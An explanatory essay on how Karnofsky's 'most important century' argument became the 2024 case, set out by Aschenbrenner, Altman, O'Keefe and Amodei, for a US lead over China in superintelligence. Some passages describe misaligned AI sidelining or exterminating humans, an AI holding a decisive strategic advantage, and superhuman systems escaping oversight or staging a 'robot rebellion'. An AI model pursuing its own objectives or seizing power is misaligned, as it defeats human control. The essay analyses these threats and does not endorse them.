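# How the claim that this is the most important century became a case for beating China to superintelligence

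## What is the claim about this century, and what is a decisive advantage?

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, set out the "most important century" hypothesis in 2021. He argued that people will probably build AI this century that can do the work of scientific discovery, that such AI could bring enormous technological change in a very short time, and that choices made around then could shape civilization for billions of years.

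In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner (a former researcher at the AI company OpenAI), Sam Altman (OpenAI's chief executive) and Dario Amodei (chief executive of its rival Anthropic) drew a more partisan conclusion from similar premises. They argued that the United States and its allies should stay ahead of authoritarian states in building the most powerful AI. A US congressional commission recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) pointed out that the case for racing depends on the assumption that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage over the rest.

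Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do roughly all the cognitive work humans can do. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) defines it as AI that matches the most competent humans on most cognitive tasks. Superintelligence (sometimes shortened to ASI) is AI that far exceeds human performance across nearly all cognitive tasks. An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in AI capability that some researchers expect once AI systems do the work of improving AI, because each generation would speed up the building of the next.

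### Karnofsky's argument

Karnofsky made his case in a series of posts on his blog, Cold Takes. It centres on a technology that he called PASTA in *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1*, short for "process for automating scientific and technological advancement". PASTA is AI that can do essentially all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology. He pictured many systems with different jobs rather than a single machine. Some would write papers, some would check papers for errors, and some would manage the others, until together they could do everything that research had required of humans. His definition does not specify how much faster science would have to go.

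He then made an economic argument. For most of history, more resources fed more people, more people had more ideas, and more ideas produced more resources. Karnofsky's summary of the series illustrates this loop with a toy case in which eight ideas each multiply the food supply by 1.5. Eight units of food become 8 × 1.5⁸, or about 205, which feeds 205 people, who then have 205 ideas. The loop broke a couple of hundred years ago, when population growth levelled off and extra resources made people richer but not more numerous. PASTA would restore it, because people could use extra resources to build more AI systems, which would produce more ideas.

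Karnofsky noted that standard growth models give infinite productivity this century if some technology fully automates innovation. The infinity is not a literal forecast, and he pointed out that the galaxy has too few atoms to sustain even today's growth rate for another 10,000 years. But the models describe what happens when the number of human minds no longer limits the supply of ideas.

Karnofsky wrote that something narrower than AGI would be plenty for his argument, which did not rely on an intelligence explosion either. AI systems only as good as humans at making more such systems could cause explosive progress, because they could copy themselves and run at higher speeds.

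Karnofsky's last step was to argue that the results could last. One technology he thought PASTA might quickly bring about was "digital people", conscious minds that exist as software. They need not age or die, and whoever set up their virtual environment could program it to reset whenever, say, a different ruler came to power. A society like that could keep its founding character for a very long time while it spread through the galaxy, and Karnofsky thought the result could be a utopia, a dystopia or anything in between. His roadmap to the series lists two follow-up posts on weak points in the argument, one on how complete the automation has to be and one on how exactly AI would lock in the long-run future.

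In 2021 Karnofsky put the chance of "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, at over 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. He relied mainly on a method called biological anchors, which estimates how much it would cost to train a model as big as a human brain on the hardest tasks humans do, and when someone could be expected to pay for it. According to a table on Cold Takes, that method gave more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2055 and about 80% by 2100, so his own long-range estimates were somewhat lower. He also warned that AI forecasting had no established field of experts, and so no expert consensus to rely on.

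Those numbers are now out of date. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 2,778 experts gave a 50% chance that AI could outperform humans on nearly all tasks by 2047. Writing in October 2026, they report that many people expect AGI within a decade and that a few think it has already arrived. These estimates are for AGI or something close to it, which is not what Karnofsky was forecasting, but people clearly expect advanced AI sooner than they used to.

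Karnofsky wrote that "humanity as a whole" faced huge risks and opportunities, and his summary of the series names no country that ought to benefit. He thought it very unclear whether the transition would be good or bad. Instead of a call to action, he issued a "Call to Vigilance" and asked people who found the argument convincing not to rush into action. He described wanting one's home country to lead the world in AI research as one of the ordinary ways of looking at the matter, and contrasted it with seeking the best outcome for the whole world. Still, the later argument for beating China came from people he knew, and his acknowledgements name Dario Amodei as one of three people from whom much of his thinking came.

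### Caution and competition

In *How to make the best of the most important century?* (September 2021), Karnofsky described two views of what to do if the argument is right. People who hold the caution frame think the worst outcomes come from building something like PASTA too fast or too recklessly, so they want major powers to trust each other more and governments and investors to put less money into rushing to build it. People who hold the competition frame care most about who builds it first. If PASTA appears first in one country, that country's government could end up making many of the crucial decisions about the technologies that follow. They might therefore push for more AI investment in less authoritarian countries, or try to speed up companies whose leaders seem wise.

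The case for caution rests on a ranking of the ways the transition could go, which Karnofsky gave from worst to best:

1. **Misaligned AI.** AI systems pursue objectives of their own, and sideline humans or drive them extinct.
2. **Adversarial technological maturity.** Rival countries or coalitions, with AIs or digital people that can copy themselves without limit, try furiously to outgrow each other or go to war. A single totalitarian regime could end up entrenched across much of the galaxy.
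3. **Negotiation and governance.** Countries plan ahead and strike deals, for instance on how many digital people each may create and in which region of space.
4. **Reflection.** The world coordinates well enough to put off every irreversible step. People then have time for what the philosopher Toby Ord calls the "Long Reflection", a sustained period in which to decide together what they want from the future.

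He did not treat the order as absolute. A technological contest that handed power to people who deliberately inflict suffering could be worse than misaligned AI.

The competition and caution frames often lead to opposite recommendations. The competition frame supports moving as fast as possible and taking a harder line abroad, while under the caution frame haste is one of the main things to avoid. Which to favour depends heavily on how hard it is to build powerful AI that does not pursue objectives of its own, which researchers call the alignment problem. If it is very hard, rushing makes the worst outcome on the list more likely, and which country rushes matters much less. If it is easy, whoever builds advanced AI first will probably be able to use it effectively, so the main question is who that will be. Karnofsky could not settle this by appeal to experts, because they disagreed widely.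 In an informal survey he cited, sent to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, some respondents put the chance that alignment failures would drastically worsen the future below 5% and others put it above 95%.

He nonetheless expected people to overrate competition, for what he thought were poor reasons. People find it more stirring to help the good guys beat the bad guys than to avoid a disaster nobody intended, and they tend to be overconfident about who the good guys are. Speeding up a favoured country or company is also lucrative and exciting work. Misaligned AI sounds like science fiction, and a rival state is easier to fear than a badly designed system. These are reasons to distrust how persuasive the competition frame feels, though they don't show that it is wrong.

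Karnofsky put "serious weight on both frames" and said he was quite uncertain which was more helpful. He also saw that they could be combined. Someone who cares mostly about caution might still want haste now, so that one country gets far enough ahead to slow down later and concentrate on avoiding misaligned AI. A country could also race, win by a wide margin and then make a series of good decisions that prevent adversarial technological maturity. People who later argued for an American lead would emphasize this possibility.

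By January 2023, Karnofsky was worried that his own side's messages could backfire. *Spreading messages to help with the most important century* describes someone trying to persuade a friend that AI could soon be very powerful and that building it hastily could be dangerous. The friend absorbs only the first point, which is easier to understand, and sets out to help the right country build it first. Karnofsky said he had seen this happen in "multiple significant instances" but gave no examples. He worried most about national security officials. In *How major governments can help with the most important century*, he called governments "far too oriented toward the competition frame" and advised them, first of all, to avoid premature actions such as ramping up research to make AI more capable.

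Karnofsky has since joined Anthropic, one of the companies competing to build the most advanced AI. In a July 2025 interview with Wiblin (2025) for the 80,000 Hours podcast, he rejected the common view that AI companies all want to slow down and race only because they feel forced to.

### Decisive advantage

The competition frame is strongest if a small lead in AI turns into a huge lead in everything else, which Karnofsky thought possible. In *Transformative AI issues (not just misalignment)*, he reasoned that if AI can deliver the equivalent of hundreds of years of progress in a few months, a country that builds it a few months early could have technology that is in effect hundreds of years ahead. He compared such a country to the smallish European states that once took over much of the world. He called the question of who leads "enormously important", but thought people generally overrated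 it relative to misaligned AI.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage as a level of "technological and other advantages" sufficient for "complete world domination". He was asking about any project that builds machine intelligence, so the holder could be a government, a company, a small team or the AI system itself. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) gives a stricter definition, under which the holder must have an effective countermeasure to every possible move by its opponents.

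Bostrom gave an example of how a modest lead could be enough. Suppose an AI project needs nine months to get from human-level ability to a system that does most of the work of improving itself, and only three more months to reach strong superintelligence. A project with a six-month lead would then reach superintelligence three months before its rival's system began doing most of the work of improving itself. Although the lead is still six months, the difference in capability becomes enormous because progress speeds up sharply at the end.

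Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, led an online discussion of Bostrom's chapter in which the AI researcher Paul Christiano agreed that very fast changes in capability would bring a decisive strategic advantage, especially if they surprised most of the world. Without such changes, he saw little reason to think AI was exceptional in this respect.

A decisive strategic advantage is hard to obtain, and what it requires changes over time. The entry on *Decisive strategic advantage* at the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, says that technology sufficient to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be sufficient today. Domination may also be much harder than destruction, since whoever holds the advantage might have to be safe from every existing or future attack. A state that can destroy its rivals' cities has no decisive strategic advantage over them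 if they can still destroy its own.

A decisive military advantage is a lead that lets one state defeat any rival, including by disabling its nuclear forces. Katzke and Futerman argue that superintelligence could provide one only if military capability leapt forward very quickly and the new capability undermined existing deterrents, above all a nuclear power's ability to credibly threaten retaliation. If the gains were gradual, other states could build their own systems and keep rough parity, or stop the leader's project before it finished.

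The difference between the two is easiest to see in 1945, when the United States alone had the atomic bomb. One participant in Grace's discussion suggested that it could have dominated the world by striking Soviet cities at once and then quickly replenishing its small stock of bombs. Another replied that the Soviet Union had just recovered from losing much of its army and most of its manufacturing capacity, and would more likely have overrun the rest of Europe. On this second view, an overwhelming weapon does not by itself give a country control of the world. A decisive strategic advantage might also come without an attack, and *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) raises the possibility of winning one through propaganda and extremely effective persuasion.

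Writers on the AI race often use Bostrom's term for both ideas. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* applies it to a nation with enough military advantage to take over the world, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, connect it with a lead large enough to undermine rivals' nuclear deterrence. The case for racing depends on more assumptions than Karnofsky's 2021 argument did. His argument could hold with AI well short of superintelligence, no matter which country developed it first. Katzke and Futerman point out that a state might benefit from AGI by spreading it through its economy rather than by being the first to develop it. The case for racing depends on superintelligence arriving as a sudden jump that is big enough to overcome a nuclear deterrent.

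## How did "Situational Awareness" turn the claim into a case for an American victory?

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page series of essays arguing that superintelligence would probably exist by 2030 and that the United States must be the country that builds it. He had spent the previous year on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which looked for ways to control AI systems smarter than people. After OpenAI fired him in April 2024, he founded an investment fund for AGI and launched it alongside the essays, so he stood to make money if investors came to share his view.

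The news site Axios, in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024), called the series a "massive, provocative essay" that relied on a good deal of speculation but usefully described what Silicon Valley insiders were telling each other. The series also reached people who work on national security. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on protecting American AI research from spies and saboteurs, says the idea of a Manhattan Project for superintelligence had circulated in Silicon Valley for years and became mainstream with Aschenbrenner's "influential manifesto".

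Reduced to its steps, his argument runs as follows:

1. By 2027, AI systems will plausibly be able to do the work of an AI researcher.
2. These systems will automate AI research, and superintelligence will follow within a year or a few years.
3. Whoever has superintelligence first will be able to defeat any other military, perhaps with a lead of only months.
4. China can catch up by building chips and power plants, and by stealing American algorithms or finished models.
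5. A dictatorship with superintelligence could impose its will abroad and make its rule at home permanent.
6. A treaty would not hold, because each side would gain too much by breaking it.
7. The United States and its allies must therefore stay well ahead, which means locking down the AI companies and running a government project.

Aschenbrenner presented this as the most likely course for the decade, but wrote that he had almost certainly got important parts of the story wrong.

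### AGI in 2027 and superintelligence soon after

The 2027 date comes from extending trends. In *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, Aschenbrenner compared GPT-2, OpenAI's language model of 2019, to a preschooler, and GPT-4, its model of 2023, to a smart high-school student. He traced the improvement to three sources and asked whether it would continue. The first was computing power, since GPT-4's training used about 3,000 to 10,000 times as much as GPT-2's. The second was better algorithms, which get the same result from less computing and in his view had contributed a further 10 to 100 times. The third was "unhobbling", his term for removing obvious handicaps, for instance by giving a chatbot tools and letting it work on a task as an agent.

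Aschenbrenner expected computing power to grow another hundredfold by the end of 2027, possibly close to a thousandfold, and better algorithms to add about another hundredfold. The combined increase would be between 10,000 and 100,000 times, and his headline figure was 100,000. He reasoned that if that much growth had already taken AI models from the level of a preschooler to that of a high-school student, the same growth again could take them to something like the level of an expert researcher.

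He acknowledged that the trend could break because companies were running out of text. Meta had trained its Llama 3 model on more than 15 trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models process), while a public copy of much of the internet held only about 30 trillion once researchers had removed duplicates. Training on the same text many times soon stops helping. Without new methods, he wrote, progress would level off despite the enormous investment. He expected companies to find such methods, but they had stopped publishing their research, so he had to rely partly on insiders' confidence.

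Trent Kannegieter argued in Lawfare in August 2024 that the 2027 date rested on assumptions that needed scrutiny. Two years later, *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), an EA Forum post that its author drafted with substantial help from the AI model Claude, listed the forecast as still open. According to the post, computing power and algorithms had improved at roughly the pace Aschenbrenner expected, and investment had exceeded his projections. AI systems had become strong programmers, but as of mid-2026 nobody had shown one completing a whole research project on its own.

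Most forecasters in the scorecard's table expect AGI later than Aschenbrenner did. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, put the chance at about 50% by 2030, the forecasting group Samotsvety put it at about 28% by 2030, and in February 2026 forecasters on Metaculus gave 50% by 2033. The table is second-hand and mixes different definitions of AGI. It also gives a median date of 2040 for an expert survey, apparently the same one for which Rendall and colleagues report 2047. But even the later date would only postpone Aschenbrenner's argument. The argument depends much more on how fast AI improves once it can do AI research, because a lead of a few months matters little if progress is slow.

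He took up that question in *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, where he estimated how many automated researchers a company could run. He assumed that by 2027 there would be tens of millions of GPUs, the chips that run AI models, and that together they could produce about a trillion tokens an hour. If a person thinks at 100 tokens a minute, that equals the thinking of about 170 million people, which he rounded up to 200 million. He then set aside half the chips for experiments, which left 100 million automated researchers, compared with a few hundred human researchers at a leading AI company in 2024. He thought the automated researchers could make a decade's progress in algorithms in a year or less.

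Aschenbrenner claimed only a tenfold speed-up from roughly a million times more research labour because automated researchers would have no more computing power for their experiments than human researchers would. He considered this the most important bottleneck, but argued that the automated researchers could still get ten times as much out of each chip by avoiding bugs, choosing their experiments better and testing ideas on small models first. He credited his friend James Bradbury with the most compelling counterargument, that tens of thousands of academics already do machine-learning research and contribute little to progress at the leading companies.

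Aschenbrenner also had to show that the process would not stall as good ideas became harder to find. He estimated that algorithms had become about 100 times more efficient in four years, while the research effort at a leading company had grown perhaps 10 times. If a hundredfold improvement lets a company run 100 times as many automated researchers, and the next hundredfold improvement needs only 10 times as many, each round of progress would supply more researchers than the next one requires.

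This calculation counts researchers but leaves out the chips they use. By Aschenbrenner's own figures, the computing power behind leading models had grown about as fast as algorithms had improved. Some of the progress he attributed to people may have come from having more chips for experiments, and adding automated researchers would not add chips. He answered that more efficient algorithms let the same chips run more experiments, which helps his case but doesn't settle how fast progress would be. He ruled out an overnight explosion and thought it most reasonable to expect one over a year, or at most a few years.

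### Why China could catch up, and what a dictatorship could do

Aschenbrenner thought superintelligence would compress decades of military research into a few years, so that the leader could defeat even a nuclear-armed country as easily as the American-led coalition beat Iraq in 1991. He therefore considered it intolerable to come second to a hostile country.

Aschenbrenner thought China was well behind in 2024. He judged its best models comparable to those of second-tier American companies, and some relied heavily on models that American companies had released openly. He expected this to change once the Chinese Communist Party took AGI seriously. China could already make chips on a 7-nanometre process, which Nvidia had used a few years earlier. The Chinese chips cost perhaps two or three times as much as Nvidia's for the same performance, but he thought China could afford the difference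 because chips are only part of the cost of a data centre.

He thought electricity would be a tighter limit than chips. The largest computing cluster he foresaw would need 100 gigawatts, and in a decade China had added about as much generating capacity as the United States had in total. According to *Summary of Situational Awareness*, another EA Forum post, he believed the United States could still power its data centres at home with natural gas.

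China might not need to build as much if it could steal from American labs. In *Lock Down the Labs*, Aschenbrenner worried about the theft of model weights, which are the numbers that make up a finished system, and of the algorithmic secrets used to build one. He expected superior algorithms to be worth as much to American companies as 10 to 100 times more computing power. But thousands of people had access to those secrets, and he thought someone could explain the essentials in an hour-long call.

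He warned that without better security the companies would leak key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months. By his account, Google DeepMind, which he thought might have the best security of any of them, had placed itself at level 0 on a scale where level 4 gives some chance of resisting attacks by the most capable states. He most feared that China might steal an automated AI researcher just before the intelligence explosion. China could then start an explosion of its own, even if it had been far behind until then.

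Aschenbrenner expected open models, whose weights anyone can download, to fall further behind as companies stopped sharing their methods. The scorecard marks that forecast as wrong, because by mid-2026 the best open Chinese models were only about three to six months behind the closed ones. If that estimate is right, secrecy can delay China but can't shut it out. One commenter replied that the open models were still too far behind to make an arms race less urgent. On Aschenbrenner's own assumptions, even a few months could matter, so the finding weakens the case for locking down the labs but doesn't refute it.

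Aschenbrenner then described what a dictator could do with superintelligence. Dictators today depend on soldiers and police officers who may refuse orders or turn against them. He imagined robotic forces programmed to obey perfectly, and AI systems that check every citizen for signs of dissent. Coups and revolts would become impossible, so a regime might never fall. Karnofsky had worried about permanent totalitarian rule in general, and Aschenbrenner applied the worry to the Chinese Communist Party. He admitted he didn't know the party's intentions, and argued from its record, including the mass detention of Uyghurs and the crackdown in Hong Kong.

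Aschenbrenner preferred democracies because they let people discover and correct their mistakes, not because he thought they had better values. He said he did not know what the right values were. But this is a reason to keep superintelligence away from any unchecked ruler, including an American one. He thought whoever controlled superintelligence could quite possibly overthrow the US government, and he expected almost anyone with that power to feel a "terrible temptation" to use it. So an American victory would protect freedom only if American checks and balances survived it.

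### Why he thought a treaty would fail

Aschenbrenner thought it "fanciful" to hope that an international safety treaty would prevent a race between the United States and China. He reasoned that the two governments would take the risks seriously enough to sign one only if they believed that superintelligence was coming and would be immensely powerful. But they would then also believe that falling a few months behind could mean falling behind for good, so each would be tempted to cheat and would expect the other to do the same. The danger, which he called "breakout", was that one side would race ahead to superintelligence before the other could respond. He added that climate treaties had achieved little, although he considered climate change a dramatically easier problem.

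In a footnote he explained why some arms control had nonetheless worked. In the 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to deep nuclear cuts but kept thousands of weapons each. If one had secretly built more, the other could still have destroyed it in return, so cheating would have gained little. He argued that agreements are unstable when they reduce weapons to very low numbers or when technology is changing fast. In a world with no nuclear weapons, a country that secretly built a few could threaten everyone else. He also cited research on the arms limits after the First World War, including the Washington Naval Treaty, as evidence that disarmament during rapid change had made things less stable. He thought AI resembled these unstable cases.

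The footnote's argument against a treaty explicitly depends on a lead of mere months being utterly decisive. If superintelligence arrived gradually, or if a modest lead could not defeat a nuclear power, a country that cheated would gain less and the other side would have time to catch up.

The argument also assumes that a country could cheat without being stopped in time. One of Aschenbrenner's forecasts makes this harder to believe. He expected the largest clusters to need as much power as a large country's cities, so a new one would be difficult to hide. But he also thought that a country that stole an automated researcher could start an intelligence explosion on chips it already had. Inspectors would then have to watch what existing data centres were doing, which is much harder than finding new ones.

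Aschenbrenner's Cold War example also leaves room for an agreement he did not discuss. The arms cuts of the 1980s worked because both sides kept enough weapons to deter each other. A similar agreement on AI might let both countries keep advanced systems at about the same level and limit how fast either could improve them. This would still fail if a short burst of secret progress were enough to win, but it would be less fragile than a total ban.

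### The government project and the end of the race

Aschenbrenner did not trust private companies to protect a lead or to use it wisely. In *IV. The Project*, he predicted that the US government would have some kind of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. It would not have to nationalize the companies, which he thought might merge more or less voluntarily into a joint venture and work with the Department of Defense much as Boeing or Lockheed Martin does. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would spend trillions on chips and power.

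"Situational Awareness" predicted that the government would act late and then all at once. In early March 2020 many officials were still dismissing Covid, and within weeks Congress had appropriated trillions of dollars. The atomic bomb followed a similar course. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard drafted Einstein's letter warning the President that a bomb was possible. But Enrico Fermi at first received only $6,000 for his research, and a full-scale effort didn't begin until December 1941.

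Aschenbrenner had other reasons for wanting a government project besides stopping spies. He didn't want the head of a company to command what he considered the most powerful weapon ever built. He also thought competing companies might refuse to slow down when safety required it. But he was wary of government secrecy too. Even the Vice President hadn't known about the Manhattan Project, so Aschenbrenner suggested that the Senate confirm the officials in charge this time.

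Aschenbrenner wrote that his main claim, that the government would take over whether anyone liked it or not, was "not normative, but descriptive." But he also called the project the only sane option and said it would be better to start early, which made his forecast a recommendation as well. Readers who accepted that a government project was inevitable had little reason to ask whether it was wise.

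The project was meant to lead to a settlement. Aschenbrenner wanted the democracies to lead by about two years, partly so that they could use some of that time to work on safety. The allies would pool their resources under something like the Quebec Agreement, the secret pact in which Roosevelt and Churchill agreed to develop nuclear weapons together and not to use them without each other's consent. Once it was clear that the United States would win, it would offer China and other adversaries a deal. They would give up their own superintelligence projects and accept safety rules and restrictions on technology with military uses. In return, they would share in the peaceful benefits, and the United States would promise not to interfere in their affairs or use superintelligence to attack them.

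He thought China would accept because it would know it had lost, and he wanted to make the offer in time to prevent a desperate attack on Western data centres. His model was the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries without nuclear weapons agree not to acquire them and receive help with civilian nuclear power. He called it the only approach shown to work.

The precedent fits his plan less well than he suggested. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated the treaty together while they were nuclear rivals, and neither had won the arms race when it opened for signature in 1968.

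The timing would also be dangerous. Aschenbrenner observed in another footnote that rivals would have a strong incentive to disable a country's superintelligence clusters before it pulled irreversibly ahead. The offer would have to come after China believed it had lost but before it attacked. China would also have to trust a promise of noninterference that the United States could by then break without fear of retaliation. Aschenbrenner hoped that allies would check American power, but he did not explain what would make the promise binding.

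Noninterference might also leave the people of China under the permanent dictatorship he began by warning about. The deal he sketched would keep their government from ruling the world, but unless the deal's restrictions on dangerous uses covered domestic policing, the government could still use advanced AI to watch its citizens and suppress revolt.

### What changed from Karnofsky's argument

Karnofsky and Aschenbrenner both expected AI to automate research and thereby speed up its own improvement, and both thought the results could become permanent. They also both worried about AI escaping human control. Karnofsky had even described the strategy that Aschenbrenner adopted, in which one country races to get a clear lead and then uses that lead to proceed carefully.

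| | Karnofsky (2021) | Aschenbrenner (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Who needs protecting | Humanity as a whole, including future generations | The free world first, and everyone else through a settlement that it leads |
| Main threat | Misaligned AI, then a hostile contest between great powers | An authoritarian state with superintelligence, or a close race that ends in mass destruction |
| Time scale | AI this century, with effects that last billions of years | AGI around 2027 and superintelligence by about 2030, with leads measured in months |
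| Remedy | More trust between major powers, less haste and more alignment research | An American lead, secure labs and a government project, followed by a deal |

In his 2021 post on Cold Takes, Karnofsky listed questions he thought people needed to answer before choosing between caution and competition. They included whether transformative AI would come within 10 to 20 years or much later, whether the final jump in capability would be sudden or gradual, whether governments or private companies should take the lead, and which governments would use the technology carefully. Aschenbrenner answered that AGI could arrive within about three years, that superintelligence would follow quickly, and that the American government should take charge. These answers all favoured competition, whereas Karnofsky's uncertainty had left room for caution as well.

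Karnofsky and Aschenbrenner differed most openly about which government to trust. Karnofsky considered which governments were least likely to use AI to entrench one group's power, and wrote that there were none he felt "great about". He thought that helping a particular country get ahead could make things better or worse, but that more inclusive values and more thoughtful leaders in any country would clearly help. Aschenbrenner thought there was no time for such improvements. If the next few years were decisive, he would have to trust the United States as it was.

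"Situational Awareness" moved from the claim that superintelligence matters to everyone to the claim that the United States must win by arguing that a small lead would be militarily decisive. Aschenbrenner wrote that American leadership in technologies such as stealth and hypersonic missiles was "highly desirable, but not strictly necessary", because a country can make up for being behind in one technology with strength in others. He thought nothing could make up for being behind in superintelligence.

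If a short lead were not decisive, China could build superintelligence first and the United States could still defend itself while it caught up. A dictatorship might entrench itself at home, but it would have much more trouble conquering anyone else. A treaty would also be easier to keep, since neither side could win by cheating for a few months. Wanting democracies to lead would still make sense, but the case for a wartime effort would be much weaker. Karnofsky had also thought that a short lead might bring an enormous advantage, but he weighed this alongside other considerations and still hoped that countries would negotiate. Aschenbrenner treated it as very likely, and concluded that negotiation would have to wait until the United States had won.

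He was still afraid of what superintelligence might do in anyone's hands. In *V. Parting Thoughts*, he called his position "AGI realism" and summed it up in three tenets: superintelligence is a matter of national security, America must lead, and "we need to not screw it up". Under the third, he warned that people could annihilate each other with the new weapons or lose control of the AI. He rejected an indefinite pause but also mocked accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible, for denying the risks.

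Aschenbrenner had worked on the problem of losing control of AI at OpenAI, and he explained it in *IIIc. Superalignment*. Companies train AI systems to behave well partly by having people rate their answers. This works only while people can tell good answers from bad ones. If a superhuman system wrote a million lines of code in a programming language it had invented, human reviewers could not tell whether the code contained a security flaw. Unless methods improved, Aschenbrenner saw no particular reason to expect such systems to keep obeying people in the long run. In his worst case, systems already running the military would stage something like a robot rebellion.

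He was nonetheless optimistic that researchers could solve the problem. He and his colleagues had tested whether a weak AI model could supervise a stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising superintelligence. The stronger model did better than its supervisor but fell short of its full ability. He expected methods like this to be good enough for systems only somewhat smarter than people. Those systems could then do most of the research needed to control their successors, if people could trust their reports.

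Aschenbrenner wrote that misaligned superintelligence was "probably not the biggest AI risk". Karnofsky had ranked misaligned AI as the worst outcome on his list, but he was comparing how bad the outcomes would be, while Aschenbrenner was judging how much danger each one posed. Someone could consistently believe that losing control would be the worst outcome but less likely than a war or a global dictatorship. Aschenbrenner thought alignment was solvable if the people in charge had enough time, and he looked to an American lead to provide it. Karnofsky had hoped to gain that time by persuading the major powers to slow down together.

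## How did the other 2024 versions of the argument differ?

Four other texts from the second half of 2024 argued that the United States should lead the world in AI, but none repeated Aschenbrenner's whole argument. Sam Altman and Cullen O'Keefe each published an essay in July, Dario Amodei published one in October, and a commission that advises Congress on China issued its annual report in November. They differed over who should build the technology, what kind of lead the country needed and how it should use that lead.

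### Altman's choice between two kinds of AI

On 25 July 2024 Altman published "Who will control the future of AI?" in the Washington Post, which Axios quoted at length in *Altman urges U.S. action to beat China in AI race* (2024). He described two futures. In one, the United States and its allies build AI and spread its benefits widely. In the other, governments or movements that do not share their values use AI to keep and expand their power. "There is no third option," he wrote (Ma, 2024, *Sam Altman issues call to arms*, Fortune). He cited Vladimir Putin's remark that the winner in AI would rule the world, and China's plan to lead the field by 2030.

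Altman described a much milder defeat than Aschenbrenner did. If authoritarian governments took the lead, he expected them to keep the medical and educational benefits to themselves, force American companies to hand over users' data, spy on their own citizens in new ways and build new cyberweapons. These harms would be serious, but they could happen without superintelligence or a lead large enough to defeat a nuclear power. His case therefore rests on weaker assumptions than Aschenbrenner's, but it also supports a weaker conclusion. If losing the lead would be harmful but reversible, there is room for a third option besides victory and defeat, such as an agreement on a few rules between rivals with comparable AI.

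He asked companies and the government to protect model weights and training data from theft. He also wanted them to build many more data centres and power plants, because he thought laying fibre-optic and coaxial cable early had kept the United States at the centre of the digital revolution for decades. He wanted the government to clarify how it would apply export controls and foreign investment rules, and which chips, data and code companies could keep in data centres abroad. He also said the world needed a way to set norms for developing and deploying AI.

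Altman addressed safety mainly through the last of these, which he left vague. He had previously suggested an equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. In the article he also cited ICANN, which coordinates the internet's names and addresses, as an example. A body like ICANN could agree on technical standards but could not stop anyone from building a dangerous system. Neither Axios nor Fortune reported any specific offer to China.

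### O'Keefe's offer of shared benefits for shared rules

Two weeks earlier, Cullen O'Keefe, who had once worked at OpenAI, had made a much more definite proposal. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) took its title from "Atoms for Peace", the 1953 speech in which President Eisenhower used America's nuclear lead to offer commitments on peaceful uses and security. O'Keefe thought the United States could do something similar with AI because it and its allies controlled the hardware. They contributed more than 90% of the value of the semiconductor supply chain. TSMC, in Taiwan, made 90% of advanced AI chips, and only the Dutch company ASML could build the extreme ultraviolet machines needed to make them.

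Countries that joined would make three commitments:

- **Safety regulation.** Each member would hold its most advanced AI to common standards, which might include tests for dangerous capabilities before release, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon. Governments would monitor the largest users of cloud computing to find out who was building such systems.
- **Benefit-sharing.** The countries that gained most from AI would help the others, for instance with subsidised access to models, computing capacity or cash. The recipients would have a large say in what form the help took.
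- **Nonproliferation.** Members would keep high-risk AI away from countries outside the agreement, through export controls, better cybersecurity and perhaps mechanisms built into the chips themselves.

These commitments were meant to support one another. The shared benefits would compensate members for the burden of regulation, and export controls would keep outsiders with looser rules from undercutting them. A member that broke the rules could lose its access to chips. O'Keefe saw that a country might collect the benefits and then leave with the chips and model weights, so the help would have to be generous without being useful to a country that left. He admitted that no one yet knew how to design such help.

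O'Keefe worried most about weak rules, whichever country had them. He feared that someone would misuse advanced AI or lose control of it, and that governments would relax their laws to attract companies. In Karnofsky's terms, he began with the caution frame and wanted a lead so that those ahead could enforce caution. He left open whether only democracies could join his scheme. He noted that China had shown some willingness to prevent an AI catastrophe, and that the scheme would be much weaker if China built its own chip industry and stayed out.

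Aschenbrenner's objection to treaties applies here too, because a member that cheated and lost access to new chips might already have enough to win the race. O'Keefe acknowledged that nuclear inspections took decades to develop and that nobody knew whether governments could verify an AI agreement at an acceptable cost.

### Amodei's entente

Amodei's October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* is mostly about the good that AI could do in medicine, poor countries and elsewhere. But in a section on peace and governance, he saw no strong reason to think AI would favour democracy on its own. He expected it to improve propaganda and surveillance, which help dictators. He therefore wanted democracies to have the upper hand when someone created "powerful AI", his preferred term for what others call AGI. He meant systems smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields, with millions of copies working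 at once.

He called his plan an "entente strategy", after the title of a forthcoming paper from RAND, an American research organisation. A coalition of democracies would secure its supply of chips, build larger AI systems quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and the machines that make them. It would then use "robust military superiority" as a stick and offer, as a carrot, a share of AI's benefits to countries that supported its efforts to promote democracy. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would become isolated, until they were better off giving up the competition and taking the same deal.

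Amodei wrote that even a temporary advantage might be enough to start this process, and that the democracies might then make that advantage last. At best the result would be an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union dissolved, when liberal democracy seemed for a time to have won for good. He called the strategy his current guess and said it would require extraordinarily wise decisions about how to balance incentives and threats.

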